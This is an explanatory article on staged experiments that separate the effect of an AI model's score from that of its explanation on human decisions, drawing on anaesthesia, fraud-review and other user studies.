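# Staged experiments for measuring what an AI explanation adds: data only, data plus model score, and data plus score plus explanation

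## The three conditions and why the middle one is needed

A staged experiment on AI explanations measures how much an explanation adds to the decisions people make with the help of an AI model. Participants judge cases using the case data alone, the data with the model's output, or the data with the output and an explanation of it. Researchers in explainable AI, which tries to make AI models' outputs understandable to people, need this design because an explanation almost always comes with a prediction. If people decide better when given both, the improvement may come entirely from the prediction.

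During surgery, for example, an anaesthetist uses the patient's record and monitor readings to try to foresee hypoxaemia, a shortage of oxygen in the blood. *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery* (Lundberg, Nair and colleagues, 2017) describes a model called Prescience that reads the same data and gives the odds of hypoxaemia in the next five minutes, relative to the typical odds, as a single number. In the paper's example the number is 2.4, and a bar next to it shows the factors that multiply to give roughly that result. A high body mass index multiplies the odds by 1.9, a low tidal volume (the amount of gas the patient exhales per breath) by 1.4, all other factors together by 1.2, and a normal pulse by 0.75.

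The 2.4 is the *model score*, the model's output for one case. In other studies the score is a label such as "fail", or a probability. The breakdown is an *explanation*, which here means anything on the screen, beyond the score, that is presented as the reason the model gave that score. This one is a *feature attribution*, a list of input features with the weight each had in the score. SHAP, the method behind the Prescience bar, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. It takes the change in the prediction when one feature becomes known, and averages that change over the possible sets of other known features. LIME, another common method, fits a simple model to the complex model's behaviour around a single case and uses the simple model's weights. The display can be very plain. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), fraud analysts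 saw the six features that contributed most to a payment's risk score, in red if they raised the suspicion of fraud and in green if they lowered it.

An attribution adds no new facts about the patient. The anaesthetist already had the body mass index and the tidal volume, and the attribution shows only how heavily the model weighted them. Whether that helps anyone is an empirical question.

To answer it, an experimenter sets up three *conditions* (or arms) that differ in what the participant sees: data only; data and score; or data, score and explanation. The *score effect* is the average outcome with data and score minus the average outcome with data only. The *explanation effect* is the average outcome with all three elements minus the average outcome with data and score. The two add up to the *total effect*. A study without the middle condition can measure only the total effect. The accuracies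 below are invented.

| Invented system | Data only | Data and score | Data, score and explanation | Score effect | Explanation effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 72% | 72% | +12 points | 0 |
| B | 60% | 60% | 72% | 0 | +12 points |
| C | 60% | 78% | 72% | +18 points | −6 points |

All three systems have a total effect of 12 points, so a study that compared only the first and third conditions would find the same result for each. But if the explanations were switched off, a hospital using system A would lose nothing, one using B would lose the whole benefit, and doctors using C would perform better.

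### A gain with two possible causes

Lundberg and colleagues tested Prescience in only the first and third conditions. In their study, published in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in 2018, five practising anaesthetists viewed recorded surgeries in a web interface and estimated the risk of hypoxaemia as a multiple of the normal risk. They judged 198 cases from the information available before the operation and 523 moments during operations. Three of the doctors had Prescience's risk and its explanation for one half of the cases and only the patient data for the other half. The other two had the reverse, and no doctor judged the same case twice.

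The outcome measure was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a case that led to hypoxaemia gets a higher risk estimate than one that did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. With Prescience, the doctors' AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.76 for predictions before surgery and from 0.66 to 0.78 for predictions during surgery. Prescience alone reached 0.83 before surgery and 0.81 during it.

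This is good evidence that the package improved these doctors' estimates. Each doctor worked both with and without it, so the gain does not come from putting the better doctors in one group. But the study used only five doctors and recorded operations, with cases selected so that hypoxaemia occurred in about half of the operations and followed about a third of the moments. The researchers asked for trials during live surgery.

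The study does not show what the explanation added. A doctor who ignored the explanation and copied the score would have reached 0.83 before surgery, well above the 0.76 that the doctors achieved, so the score held more than enough information to produce the entire gain. But people do not always copy a score. The explanation may have persuaded doctors to take seriously a score they would otherwise have dismissed, in which case a score-only group would have stayed near 0.60. Or it may have given them reasons to depart from the score when they should have followed it, in which case a score-only group would have beaten 0.76. Lundberg and colleagues found that a doctor who departed from Prescience's estimate was more likely to be wrong than right, but they could not tell whether the explanation had encouraged or discouraged such departures.

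*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) makes this criticism: the study compared aided with unaided doctors, so it gave no evidence that the explanations themselves were useful. The point was easy to miss because the anaesthetists had asked for reasons at the start. According to the University of Washington (2018), where the team built Prescience, they said, "We are not really satisfied with just a prediction." That request was a good reason to build explanations, but it doesn't show that the explanations improved any of the doctors' estimates.

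Medicine has not closed the gap since. Wang, Song and Wang (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, found that SHAP had become the dominant explanation method in anesthesiology, but that the field still had no standard framework for evaluating explanations. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* calls for studies that compare prediction alone with prediction plus explanation. Such studies would include the missing middle condition but not the first, in which clinicians work without the model.

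### Studies without a data-only condition

Leaving out the first condition causes a different problem, because the study then can't show whether people decide better with the AI's prediction than without it. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to judge from a short table of facts whether a student would pass a course, or whether a person's income was above a threshold. Everyone saw a prediction by the language model GPT-4o. A quarter of the participants saw no explanation, and the others read one in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Accuracy did not differ detectably between the four displays. People followed the AI more often with a neutral explanation than with none, and many of the extra predictions they followed in the explanation conditions were wrong.

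This is a sound measurement of the explanation effect, and the sample is large for the field. But it doesn't show whether the participants would have done better or worse with no AI at all. For that, Marusich and colleagues rely on earlier experiments with similar tasks, in which predictions raised accuracy substantially. This is reasonable, since the cases came from one of those experiments. However, the participants and the source of the predictions were new, and the effect of a score depends on how accurate it is compared with the people who receive it.

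The way studies label their conditions makes this gap easy to overlook. In the fact-checking experiment *Show me the evidence* (2026), participants in the "no explanation" condition still read the AI's verdict on each claim and its degree of certainty.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 80 people answered ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, with help from an AI that was right on six of them. Those who saw only the AI's answer scored 48.5%, and those who also read its reasoning scored 72.5%, an explanation effect of 24 points. But the first group would have scored 60% by copying the AI every time. Without an unaided group, we can't tell whether seeing the answer alone raised their score or lowered it. Another experiment in the paper did include an unaided group,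 which scored 24.6% against 53.5% to 60.5% for people with AI support, but it used visual puzzles, and those results don't carry over to verbal logic.

The data-only condition matters because an explanation that improves decisions may only be undoing harm caused by the score. In the experiment by Jesus and colleagues, fraud analysts were most accurate with the data alone, and a study without that condition would have missed this. Whether an experiment needs the data-only condition depends on the decision it will inform. A company that already shows its staff a score, and will keep doing so, can evaluate explanations by comparing the second and third conditions. A hospital deciding whether to introduce a system at all also needs the first.

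### Where the design came from

The staged experiment grew out of a debate about what should count as evaluating an explanation. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) complained that researchers relied on a sense that "you'll know it when you see it", and sorted evaluations into three levels. In functionally-grounded evaluation, researchers use no human subjects and instead calculate a formal property of a model or explanation, such as how few features it uses, as a stand-in for quality. In human-grounded evaluation, people who need no special expertise do simplified tasks, such as choosing the better of two explanations. In application-grounded evaluation, real users do all or part of their real task, and researchers check whether the explanation helps, for example by counting the errors doctors make when diagnosing patients. Each level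 takes more resources than the one before and gives better evidence of practical use.

The levels cover who takes part and what they do, but not which displays to compare. Jesus and colleagues, most of them at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, made that comparison an explicit part of a method they named XAI Test (XAI is short for explainable AI). The method is an application-grounded experiment with hypotheses and statistical tests fixed in advance, and with at least three stages: *Data Only*, *Data + ML Model Score* and *Data + ML Model Score + Explanations*. The first stage shows nothing from the model and serves as the baseline. The second adds the score, so that the explanation can be the only difference between the second and third stages.

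Buçinca, Lin and colleagues had made the same comparison a year earlier in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020). They asked people to judge from photographs whether the fat content of a meal exceeded a given percentage. Participants were right 46% of the time without AI, 68% with a recommendation and 74% with a recommendation and an explanation. The score effect was 22 points and the explanation effect 6, though the first two groups had only 18 and 19 members.

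User experiments of any kind remain rare. The title of the 2025 survey *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* states its main finding. The survey also cites an earlier count in which 17 of 25 papers on explainable reinforcement learning had no user testing.

### Why decisions have to be measured

Even researchers who recruit people often avoid measuring decisions. Some ask participants to guess what the model will output, a task known as forward simulation, which Doshi-Velez and Kim list among the human-grounded tests. Someone who can predict a model presumably understands it and might notice when it is about to go wrong. But when the model errs, the task rewards participants for predicting the error, even though the correct decision would be to reject it. Amarasinghe and colleagues add that hardly anyone's job involves predicting a model's output.

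Simulation also forces people to study the explanation, since they have little else to go on. At work they can skip it. Buçinca and colleagues tested whether this changes the results, using the same meals and a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. One type of explanation showed four similar plates with known fat content, and the other listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. In the simulation task, 183 people predicted 64% of the AI's answers correctly with either type, and most preferred the similar plates. In the decision task, with 102 other people, most of those who saw explanations preferred the ingredient list. But when the AI was wrong, they gave the right answer 63% of the time with the similar plates and 48% of the time with the ingredients.

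The simulation scores did not show the 15-point difference, and the people making real decisions preferred the display that helped them less. People doing the simulation task happened to prefer the better one. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results. They suggest that checking a list of ingredients takes mental effort, which people who had a recommendation could avoid by trusting the AI. In a small follow-up that fits this account, 8 of 11 people who did the decision task while thinking aloud preferred the similar plates, as in the simulation task, perhaps because talking made them attend to the explanations.

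Asking people whether an explanation helped them fails in other settings too. *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) reports on an experiment based on a simplified version of matching scientific papers to reviewers. Participants read a summary and picked the article that fitted it from several candidates. Most of those who saw highlights from popular explanation methods believed the highlights helped, yet they made significantly worse choices than people who saw no explanation. In Cohen and colleagues' visual-puzzle research, 27 people answered each puzzle three times, first alone, then with the AI's answer, then with an explanation. Accuracy went from 37.0% to 49.8% to 48.8%. Average confidence, on a five-point scale, went from 3.66 to 3.61 to 3.81, rising only after the explanation was added, when accuracy did not improve.

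Ratings of the explanation's usefulness also have no baseline to subtract, because people in the data-only condition see no AI output and people in the middle condition see a score but no explanation.

Ratings are sometimes a good guide to which explanations help. On the LSAT questions, participants gave the highest ratings to the explanations that helped them most, but Cohen and colleagues knew this only because they had also measured accuracy. Ratings can also suggest whether people will use a display, and Chen and Talwalkar recommend cheap, noisy evaluations to narrow down the candidates before an expensive study with real users.

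## Choosing the task, the cases and the outcome measure: two studies of fraud analysts

A researcher who measures decisions must still choose which cases people judge, what they may do with each one, and what counts as a good result. Two experiments with the same three fraud analysts show how hard it is to compare results when those choices change. Both included all three conditions and used payments to the same online retailer, scored by the same fraud model. In the 2021 experiment by Jesus and colleagues, the analysts became less accurate when they saw the model's score. In the follow-up by Amarasinghe and colleagues, published in final form in 2024, they became more accurate. Four of the 2021 paper's seven authors also worked on the follow-up.

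### The 2021 experiment

The retailer's model is a random forest, which combines many decision trees to give every payment a risk score from 0 to 1000. The retailer's system automatically approves most payments that score below 500 and declines those above 617. Payments in between, in the "review band", go to human analysts, who look at the addresses, items, device and card history before they decide.

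Jesus and colleagues selected 1,300 payments from the review band so that about half were fraudulent. The analysts, all experienced users of the system, could approve or decline each one. They first judged 200 payments from the data alone, then another 200 with the risk score added, and then 300 with each of three explanation methods: LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, which is made for models built from decision trees. The researchers gave about one payment in eight to all three analysts to see how often they agreed.

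In the table, agreement is Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when people always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance.

| Condition | Payments | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Honest payments blocked | Seconds per decision | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 | 0.41 |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 | −0.02 |
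| Data, score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 | 0.53 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 | 0.30 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 | 0.15 |

The score made the analysts a quarter faster, but their accuracy fell by 11 points, to roughly that of a coin toss. Both changes were statistically significant at the 10% level the researchers had chosen. The researchers had expected the score to help. Accuracy may have fallen because every payment in the review band has a score near the threshold, where the model's predictions are uncertain.

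Analysts also agreed with each other less often when they saw the model score. Any two analysts gave the same verdict on 77% of the shared payments with data alone and on 63% with the score. This is weak evidence, because few payments were shared and the analysts approved most of them, so a handful of disagreements can change kappa a lot.

Accuracy with explanations was between that of the other two conditions. None of the three explanation methods produced a statistically significant improvement over the score alone. Amarasinghe and colleagues later wrote that the 2021 paper had found a significant accuracy gain from explanations, but the paper's results table and text both show the opposite.

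Part of the 11-point drop in accuracy comes from the mix of cases rather than the score. The published rates are consistent with 92 frauds among 200 payments in the data-only condition and 104 among 196 in the score condition. The analysts approved about three in four payments whatever information they were shown, so a batch with more fraud would lower their accuracy. If exactly half the payments in each batch had been fraudulent, accuracy would have been 60.1% with data alone and 52.7% with the score, a drop of about 7 points.

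The analysts also rated each explanation, and they thought LIME helped their speed less than the other two methods did. LIME used only 34 of the model's 111 features, compared with 107 for TreeInterpreter, and one feature appeared in 90% of LIME's explanations. An analyst who keeps reading the same reason soon learns little from it. However, the analysts agreed with each other most when they had LIME.

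### A follow-up closer to the real job

Amarasinghe and colleagues objected to three things in this design. Half of the payments were fraudulent, compared with about 15% in the real review band. The outcome measure was accuracy, which treats blocking an honest customer as equal to missing a fraud, and a $10 payment as equal to a $1,000 one. The design also left out a third option that analysts have at work, which is to escalate a suspicious payment to a senior colleague, who investigates further and may call the customer.

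The follow-up therefore used the real fraud rate, added an escalate button and raised the number of payments to 500 per condition. The same analysts took part, but saw no payment they had judged before. After each decision, in every condition, they stated how confident they were and whether they had enough information. In the 2021 study, they had answered questions only about explanations.

The researchers also added two placebo explanations to test whether any effect came from an explanation's content or just from having one on the screen. One listed features picked at random from those the model uses. The other listed facts irrelevant to fraud, such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp or the last two digits of the IP address, each coloured red or green at random.

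The researchers had only three analysts, too few to give each condition its own group, so they randomly assigned payments to conditions instead. Every analyst worked through the conditions in the same order: data only, then data plus the score, then the explanations, starting with SHAP and ending with the two placebos.

### Percent Dollar Regret

Amarasinghe and colleagues defined Percent Dollar Regret to replace accuracy. It is the share of possible revenue that the retailer loses through wrong decisions, calculated from the value of each decision.

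Approving an honest payment of value *v* brings in *v* now and more later if the customer returns. Customers returned 2.3 times a year on average, and the researchers set the long-term value, λ, at three times the payment, so an approved honest payment is worth 4*v*. Blocking a fraudulent payment neither earns nor loses money.

If the analyst blocks an honest payment, the customer may try another card or leave. The researchers set the chance of losing the sale, β, at 0.5 because they could not determine it from the data. They set the chance of losing the customer's later purchases, δ, at 0.1 because the retailer was confident of keeping its customers. The expected loss is (β + δλ)*v*, or (0.5 + 0.1 × 3)*v* = 0.8*v*.

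If the analyst approves a fraud, the retailer refunds the cardholder, loses the goods and pays a surcharge. It may also attract more fraudsters and incur penalties from card processors. After talking to the analysts, the researchers set this loss, α, at three times the payment. Adding up the losses and dividing by the possible revenue gives:

Percent Dollar Regret = (0.8 × value of blocked honest payments + 3 × value of approved frauds) ÷ (4 × value of all honest payments)

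Suppose an analyst reviews ten payments of $100, two of them fraudulent, and makes one mistake. Accuracy is 90% whichever mistake it is. The eight honest payments could bring in 8 × $400 = $3,200. Blocking one honest payment loses $80, a regret of 2.5%, while approving one fraudulent payment loses $300, a regret of 9.4%.

The paper prints α as −3, which does not fit its formula. A weight of −3 makes sense in a sum of revenues, where a missed $100 fraud counts as −$300. But the formula adds up losses, so −3 would turn the missed fraud into a gain of 9.4%. The published results show that the researchers used +3. In the score condition, the analysts caught 49.3% of frauds and blocked 12% of honest payments. If all payments had the same value, +3 would give a regret of 9.1%, close to the reported 8.9%, while −3 would give about −4%.

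Under these weights, if the chance of fraud is *p*, approving a payment costs 3*pv* on average and blocking it costs 0.8(1 − *p*)*v*. Blocking is cheaper once *p* exceeds 0.8 ÷ 3.8, or 21%. An analyst who wanted only to maximize the number of correct decisions would block above 50%. Minimizing cost and maximizing correct decisions therefore call for opposite choices on every payment with a fraud risk between 21% and 50%.

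### What the follow-up found

Escalated payments count as correct in the regret figures, on the assumption that the senior analyst gets them right, but each adds 600 seconds to the decision time. Precision is the share of blocked payments that were fraudulent.

| Condition | Regret | Seconds | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Honest blocked | Precision | Approved | Declined | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
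| Data only | 9.5% | 79.2 | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 30.7% | 71.7% | 22.4% | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 51.3 | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 42.0% | 80.8% | 17.0% | 2.2% |
| SHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 38.4% | 83.1% | 13.7% | 3.2% |
| TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 37.0% | 81.7% | 15.5% | 2.8% |
| LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 43.3% | 85.2% | 12.2% | 2.6% |
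| Random features | 9.0% | 56.3 | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 42.0% | 85.5% | 13.3% | 1.2% |
| Irrelevant facts | 9.7% | 62.2 | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 36.5% | 85.8% | 12.6% | 1.6% |

This time the score raised accuracy by a significant 5.6 points but hardly changed regret. The analysts caught the same share of frauds as before and blocked fewer honest payments, an error that costs less than missing a fraud. Accuracy is a poor measure at this fraud rate, because someone who approved every payment would be right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts in any of the seven conditions. If all payments had the same value, that person's regret would be about 13%, worse than in any condition. LIME had the highest accuracy in the table and also the highest regret, apparently because the errors fell on larger payments, though the differences in regret were not statistically significant.

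The score saved 28 seconds per payment. About 22 of those seconds came from a drop in escalations from 5.9% to 2.2%, with each escalation counted as 600 seconds. The business does save that time if a senior review takes ten minutes, but the analysts themselves were only about 6 seconds quicker.

Adding explanations to the score did not significantly improve regret, accuracy or escalations. SHAP added 16 seconds per payment and TreeInterpreter added 14, both significant increases, while LIME added 6 seconds, which was not significant. Amarasinghe and colleagues found the same slowdowns in a regression that controlled for analyst and payment value.

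The placebos led to decisions about as good as those made with the genuine explanations. Regret was 9.0% with random features and 9.7% with irrelevant facts. The irrelevant facts also slowed the analysts by 11 seconds, about as much as SHAP did, so the most likely reason for the slowdown is that the analysts had more to read.

SHAP was 11 seconds slower than random features entirely because the analysts escalated more often with SHAP, and each escalation carried a 600-second penalty. Without the penalty, they spent about 48 seconds on a payment with SHAP and 49 with random features in the published figures. The researchers instead suggest that the analysts had learned to ignore explanations by the time they saw the random features, which came last.

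These results don't rule out an effect on catching fraud. Analysts caught 49% of frauds with the score alone and about 39% with explanations. The difference was not statistically significant, but at a fraud rate of 15% each condition included only about 75 frauds, so ten points amount to seven or eight payments. An experiment of this size could miss a real drop that large, and the drop would matter because missing a fraud is the more expensive error.

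Even so, the analysts became more confident. They said they were sure of 12% of their decisions with data alone, 24% with the score, and 27% with SHAP explanations, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. They also gave the available information high ratings more often with explanations (between 60% and 68% of the time) than with the score alone (54%). LIME, the method they had liked least in 2021, got the best results on both questions.

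Growing familiarity with the task may explain some of the rise in confidence, but not all of it, because confidence fell to about the score-only level with the placebos, which came last. The analysts also rated their information as worse with the placebos than with the data alone, although they still had the same data. They could evidently tell sensible explanations from silly ones, but their decisions were no better with the sensible ones.

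### What the total effect would have hidden

The effects of SHAP in the two experiments show what a comparison without the middle condition would have missed.

| SHAP | Score effect | Explanation effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 2021 | −11.0 points | +8.7 points | −2.3 points |
| Accuracy, follow-up | +5.6 points | −0.3 points | +5.3 points |
| Decision time, 2021 | −14.9 s | +1.1 s | −13.8 s |
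| Decision time, follow-up | −27.9 s | +16.0 s | −11.9 s |

A manager who saw only the total effect for 2021 would conclude that the system saved 14 seconds per payment and slightly reduced accuracy, and might remove the explanations as useless. Going by the separate effects, that would have been the worst choice available, because analysts with the score alone were 51% accurate. In the follow-up, the score produced all of the improvement, and adding SHAP lost more than half of the time the score had saved. A manager who saw only the total effect would conclude that an explained score makes analysts both faster and more accurate.

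### Why the results differ

Amarasinghe and colleagues conclude that seemingly small design choices can drastically change a study's findings. The two experiments did reach opposite findings about the score, but their findings about explanations are closer than this conclusion suggests, because neither found a significant gain in accuracy over the score alone.

We can adjust for some of the design differences. The 2021 paper gives the share of frauds caught and of honest payments blocked in each condition, so we can calculate the accuracy those rates would produce if 15% of payments were fraudulent.

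| Accuracy at 15% fraud | Data only | Data and score | Data, score and SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, recalculated | 77.0% | 72.1% | 79.5% |
| Follow-up | 76.6% | 82.2% | 81.9% |

The recalculation changes the total effect of SHAP in 2021 from a loss of 2.3 points to a gain of 2.5, although the analysts' decisions are the same. It also brings the results of the two experiments close together in the data-only and SHAP conditions, but they still differ by ten points in the score condition. Switching to Percent Dollar Regret doesn't remove this conflict either. At 15% fraud and equal payment values, the 2021 rates give a regret of 11.6% with data alone, 13.8% with the score and 11.5% with SHAP, so the score condition is still the worst.

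So neither the fraud rate's effect on the arithmetic nor the choice of measure explains the reversal. The escalate button can't have contributed much directly, since the analysts used it on only 2.2% of payments in the score condition. Chance remains a strong candidate. The 2021 score condition contained about 200 payments, and an unlucky batch would have lowered its accuracy. That would make the score look harmful compared with data only, and the explanations look helpful compared with the score alone, which is the 2021 pattern.

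The fraud rate may also have changed how the analysts behaved, and recalculation cannot correct for that. There is good evidence of such changes in other fields. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's routine screening over nine months, slowly enough that only about 1% of the cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six of them later read all 100 cases in one sitting, half of them with cancer, they missed 12%. The researchers acknowledge that the sitting also differed from clinical work in other ways, but laboratory research supports their view that rarity increased the misses. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rarer,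 people became less willing to report one, while their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. The shift was larger when they learned after every trial whether they had been right.

The fraud analysts do not seem to have adjusted in this way. With data alone, they declined 25% of payments when half were fraudulent and 22% when about one in seven was. They may have brought their usual expectations to the 2021 experiment and never noticed how much fraud it contained. Amarasinghe and colleagues similarly suggest that the analysts performed worse because the fraud rate was far from what they expected. But that should have hurt their performance in every condition, so it doesn't by itself explain why the harm showed up mainly in the score condition.

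By the follow-up, the analysts had also done the task once before, and they judged different payments. Because all these things changed together, the two experiments cannot show which mattered. A researcher would have to change one at a time to find out, for example by giving analysts batches with 15% and 50% fraud while keeping the buttons and everything else the same.

### Choices for a new experiment

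The real base rate, meaning the share of positive cases people see at work, is the safest choice when the results are meant to guide a real deployment, but it requires many cases when positives are rare. The follow-up needed 500 payments per condition to include about 75 frauds, while the 2021 experiment included twice as many frauds in 300 payments. In cancer screening, where fewer than one case in a hundred is positive, an experiment at the real rate would need thousands of healthy cases.

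An enriched sample can be a reasonable compromise if researchers report the catch rate and the false alarm rate separately, so that readers can recalculate for other base rates. But researchers should not assume that the score will have the same effect at those rates. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, first without AI and six weeks later with it. The AI's threshold was set for ordinary screening. With the AI, the share of healthy women whom the radiologists correctly cleared rose from 67% to 86%, while the share of cancers they found fell from 81% to 75%. Other radiologists, reading the same images in ordinary screening years earlier without AI, had cleared 98% of the healthy women. Most of the AI's apparent benefit came from correcting a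 tendency to over-diagnose that the enriched sample had probably created.

Participants should know the base rate and how the researchers will judge their decisions. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that an experiment can call a decision flawed only if a perfectly rational participant could have worked out the best choice from what they were told. Participants therefore need to know the possible actions, the scoring rule and enough to estimate how likely each outcome is. Of 39 studies that claimed to find flaws in people's AI-assisted decisions, only 10 met this standard in at least one condition. Hullman, Kale and Hartline also recommend that researchers use the same rule to reward participants and to evaluate them.

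The fraud follow-up falls short here because it set the weights for Percent Dollar Regret after the experiment. The analysts could not have known that a missed fraud would count nearly four times as much as a blocked honest payment of the same size. In interviews, they said they had tried to be fast and precise, and that at work their managers regularly tell them what to prioritise. The comparison between displays is still valid, since the analysts were equally uninformed in every condition. However, a high regret does not show that they judged badly by their own aims.

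Researchers could fix this problem by setting the weights in advance and telling participants what they are. Weights always involve guesses, so it also helps to recalculate the results with different ones. Amarasinghe and colleagues varied the cost of a missed fraud from one to six times the payment, along with the other weights, and found no significant difference in regret between conditions for any combination.

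Researchers should measure decision time wherever staff time costs money, but people may not work at their normal pace in an experiment. At least some analysts checked the explanations against the payment data more carefully than they probably would have at work, which may have exaggerated the slowdown. One said they stopped using explanations that made no sense and worked faster as a result. Telling analysts to treat the cases like any others would help. Researchers should also report any penalty for escalation separately from the time people actually spent, because in the follow-up the penalty hid how little the analysts had sped up.

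Participants should have the same actions available as at work, because if they are forced to choose, they have to guess when they are unsure. The researchers then have to decide how to score escalated cases. In the follow-up, an analyst who escalated everything would have had a regret of zero but taken more than ten minutes per payment, so regret and time need to be interpreted together. An even better design would have senior analysts review the escalated cases and would also count the mistakes those senior analysts make.

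Both experiments used only cases on which the model was unsure. This is right for a system in which people see only those cases, but the scores are so close together that they cannot help analysts much. A sample of all the retailer's payments would make the score look far more useful, mostly because of easy cases that no analyst would review. The restriction may also make explanations less useful. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that feature attributions may be poorly suited to cases on which the model is uncertain. We can therefore learn little from either experiment about workplaces such as radiology departments, where people also review the model's confident predictions.

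## Defining the effects and checking how much an explanation could add

In the 2021 fraud experiment, part of the drop in accuracy came from an uneven mix of payments. Researchers guard against this by randomly assigning people or cases to conditions. The groups can still differ, but only by chance. A larger sample reduces these differences, and a statistical test accounts for them.

Random assignment also gives the effects a clear meaning. No one can observe how a person would have judged the same case at the same moment with a different display, so the effect on a single decision remains unknown. But when chance forms the groups, the difference between their average outcomes is an unbiased estimate of the display's average effect. Write M for the average outcome in a condition, and D, S and E for the data, the score and the explanation:

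- Score effect = M(D, S) − M(D)
- Explanation effect = M(D, S, E) − M(D, S)
- Total effect = M(D, S, E) − M(D)

The outcome can be accuracy, regret or seconds per decision. For regret and time, a negative effect is an improvement.

The explanation effect applies only to people who already see the score, so it does not show how useful the explanations would be without one. It may also change if the score improves. Someone who has seen only the label "fraud" may learn more from a list of reasons than someone who has seen "fraud, 55% likely".

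### Explanation without a score

One more display is possible: the data and the explanation without the score. Adding it produces a two-by-two design, in which the experimenter switches the score and the explanation on and off separately. The *interaction* is the amount by which the explanation's effect changes when people can also see the score:

Interaction = [M(D, S, E) − M(D, S)] − [M(D, E) − M(D)]

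Here is an example with invented accuracies.

| | No explanation | Explanation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No score** | 60% | 62% | +2 points |
| **Score** | 68% | 75% | +7 points |
| **Difference** | +8 points | +13 points | +5 points |

The interaction is 7 − 2 = 5 points, and the total effect is 15 points. If the score is added first, it contributes 8 points and the explanation 7. If the explanation is added first, it contributes 2 points and the score 13. Unless the interaction is zero, the explanation's share of the gain therefore depends on the order. Staged experiments add the score first because most organisations would introduce the two in that order.

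*On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018) tested all four conditions. Online workers tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, and the model was right 87% of the time. Each condition had 80 participants, who each judged 20 reviews. The explanation was a heatmap that shaded the ten words with the most weight in the model. Participants were right 51.1% of the time with the review alone, 61.9% with the model's label, and 72.5% with the label and the heatmap. The heatmap without the label improved accuracy only slightly, so the interaction was positive. The slight improvement makes sense because the shading showed which words mattered but not whether they pointed to a genuine or fake review. Lai and Tan suspect that even this improvement depended on the three practice reviews. One participant had noticed many highlighted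 uses of "my" in a fake practice review and looked for the same pattern afterwards.

Lai and Tan left out the direction to avoid revealing the label, but most explanations do reveal it. With the Prescience bar, for example, an anaesthetist could recover a hidden score by multiplying the factors. If everyone worked out the score from the explanation, M(D, E) would equal M(D, S, E) and the interaction would equal minus the score effect, or −8 points in the invented example. The interaction would be negative because the experimenter had shown the score twice, but a reader might conclude that the score and the explanation interfere with each other.

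Written explanations leak the answer particularly often. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) checked whether a language model could guess an answer from the explanation alone. From human-written explanations, it guessed correctly about 85% of the time on common-sense questions and about 97% of the time on questions about how two sentences relate. To avoid such leakage, *ConSim* (2025) sets out an evaluation in which people or language models see explanations while learning to predict a classifier's output, but not while being tested.

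Some experiments with hidden predictions are better understood as tests of a different kind of assistance. In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) asked people whether a house would sell for a low, medium or high price. In one condition, participants saw how strongly each feature of the house counted for or against each price class, but not the model's prediction. A feature's weight for a class was the logarithm of how much more probable the feature is in that class than in the others. Because the three classes were equally common, the model predicted the class with the largest total weight, so participants could work out the prediction by adding up the weights. These participants made better decisions and matched fewer of the model's wrong predictions than people who saw the prediction with only the evidence for it. But every condition included some kind of evidence, so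 the experiment can't show what the evidence added to the data.

Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, asked participants which of two meals contained more of a nutrient. An explanation such as "Avocados are a significant source of fat" makes the right meal almost obvious, but hiding the recommendation still made a difference. People who saw only the explanation did better on later questions about the same nutritional fact, while people in a separate experiment who also saw the recommendation did not. Gajos and Mamykina think people had to process the explanation more deeply when they weren't given the answer. The simulated AI was always right, so the experiments can't show whether hiding the recommendation also protects people from an AI's errors.

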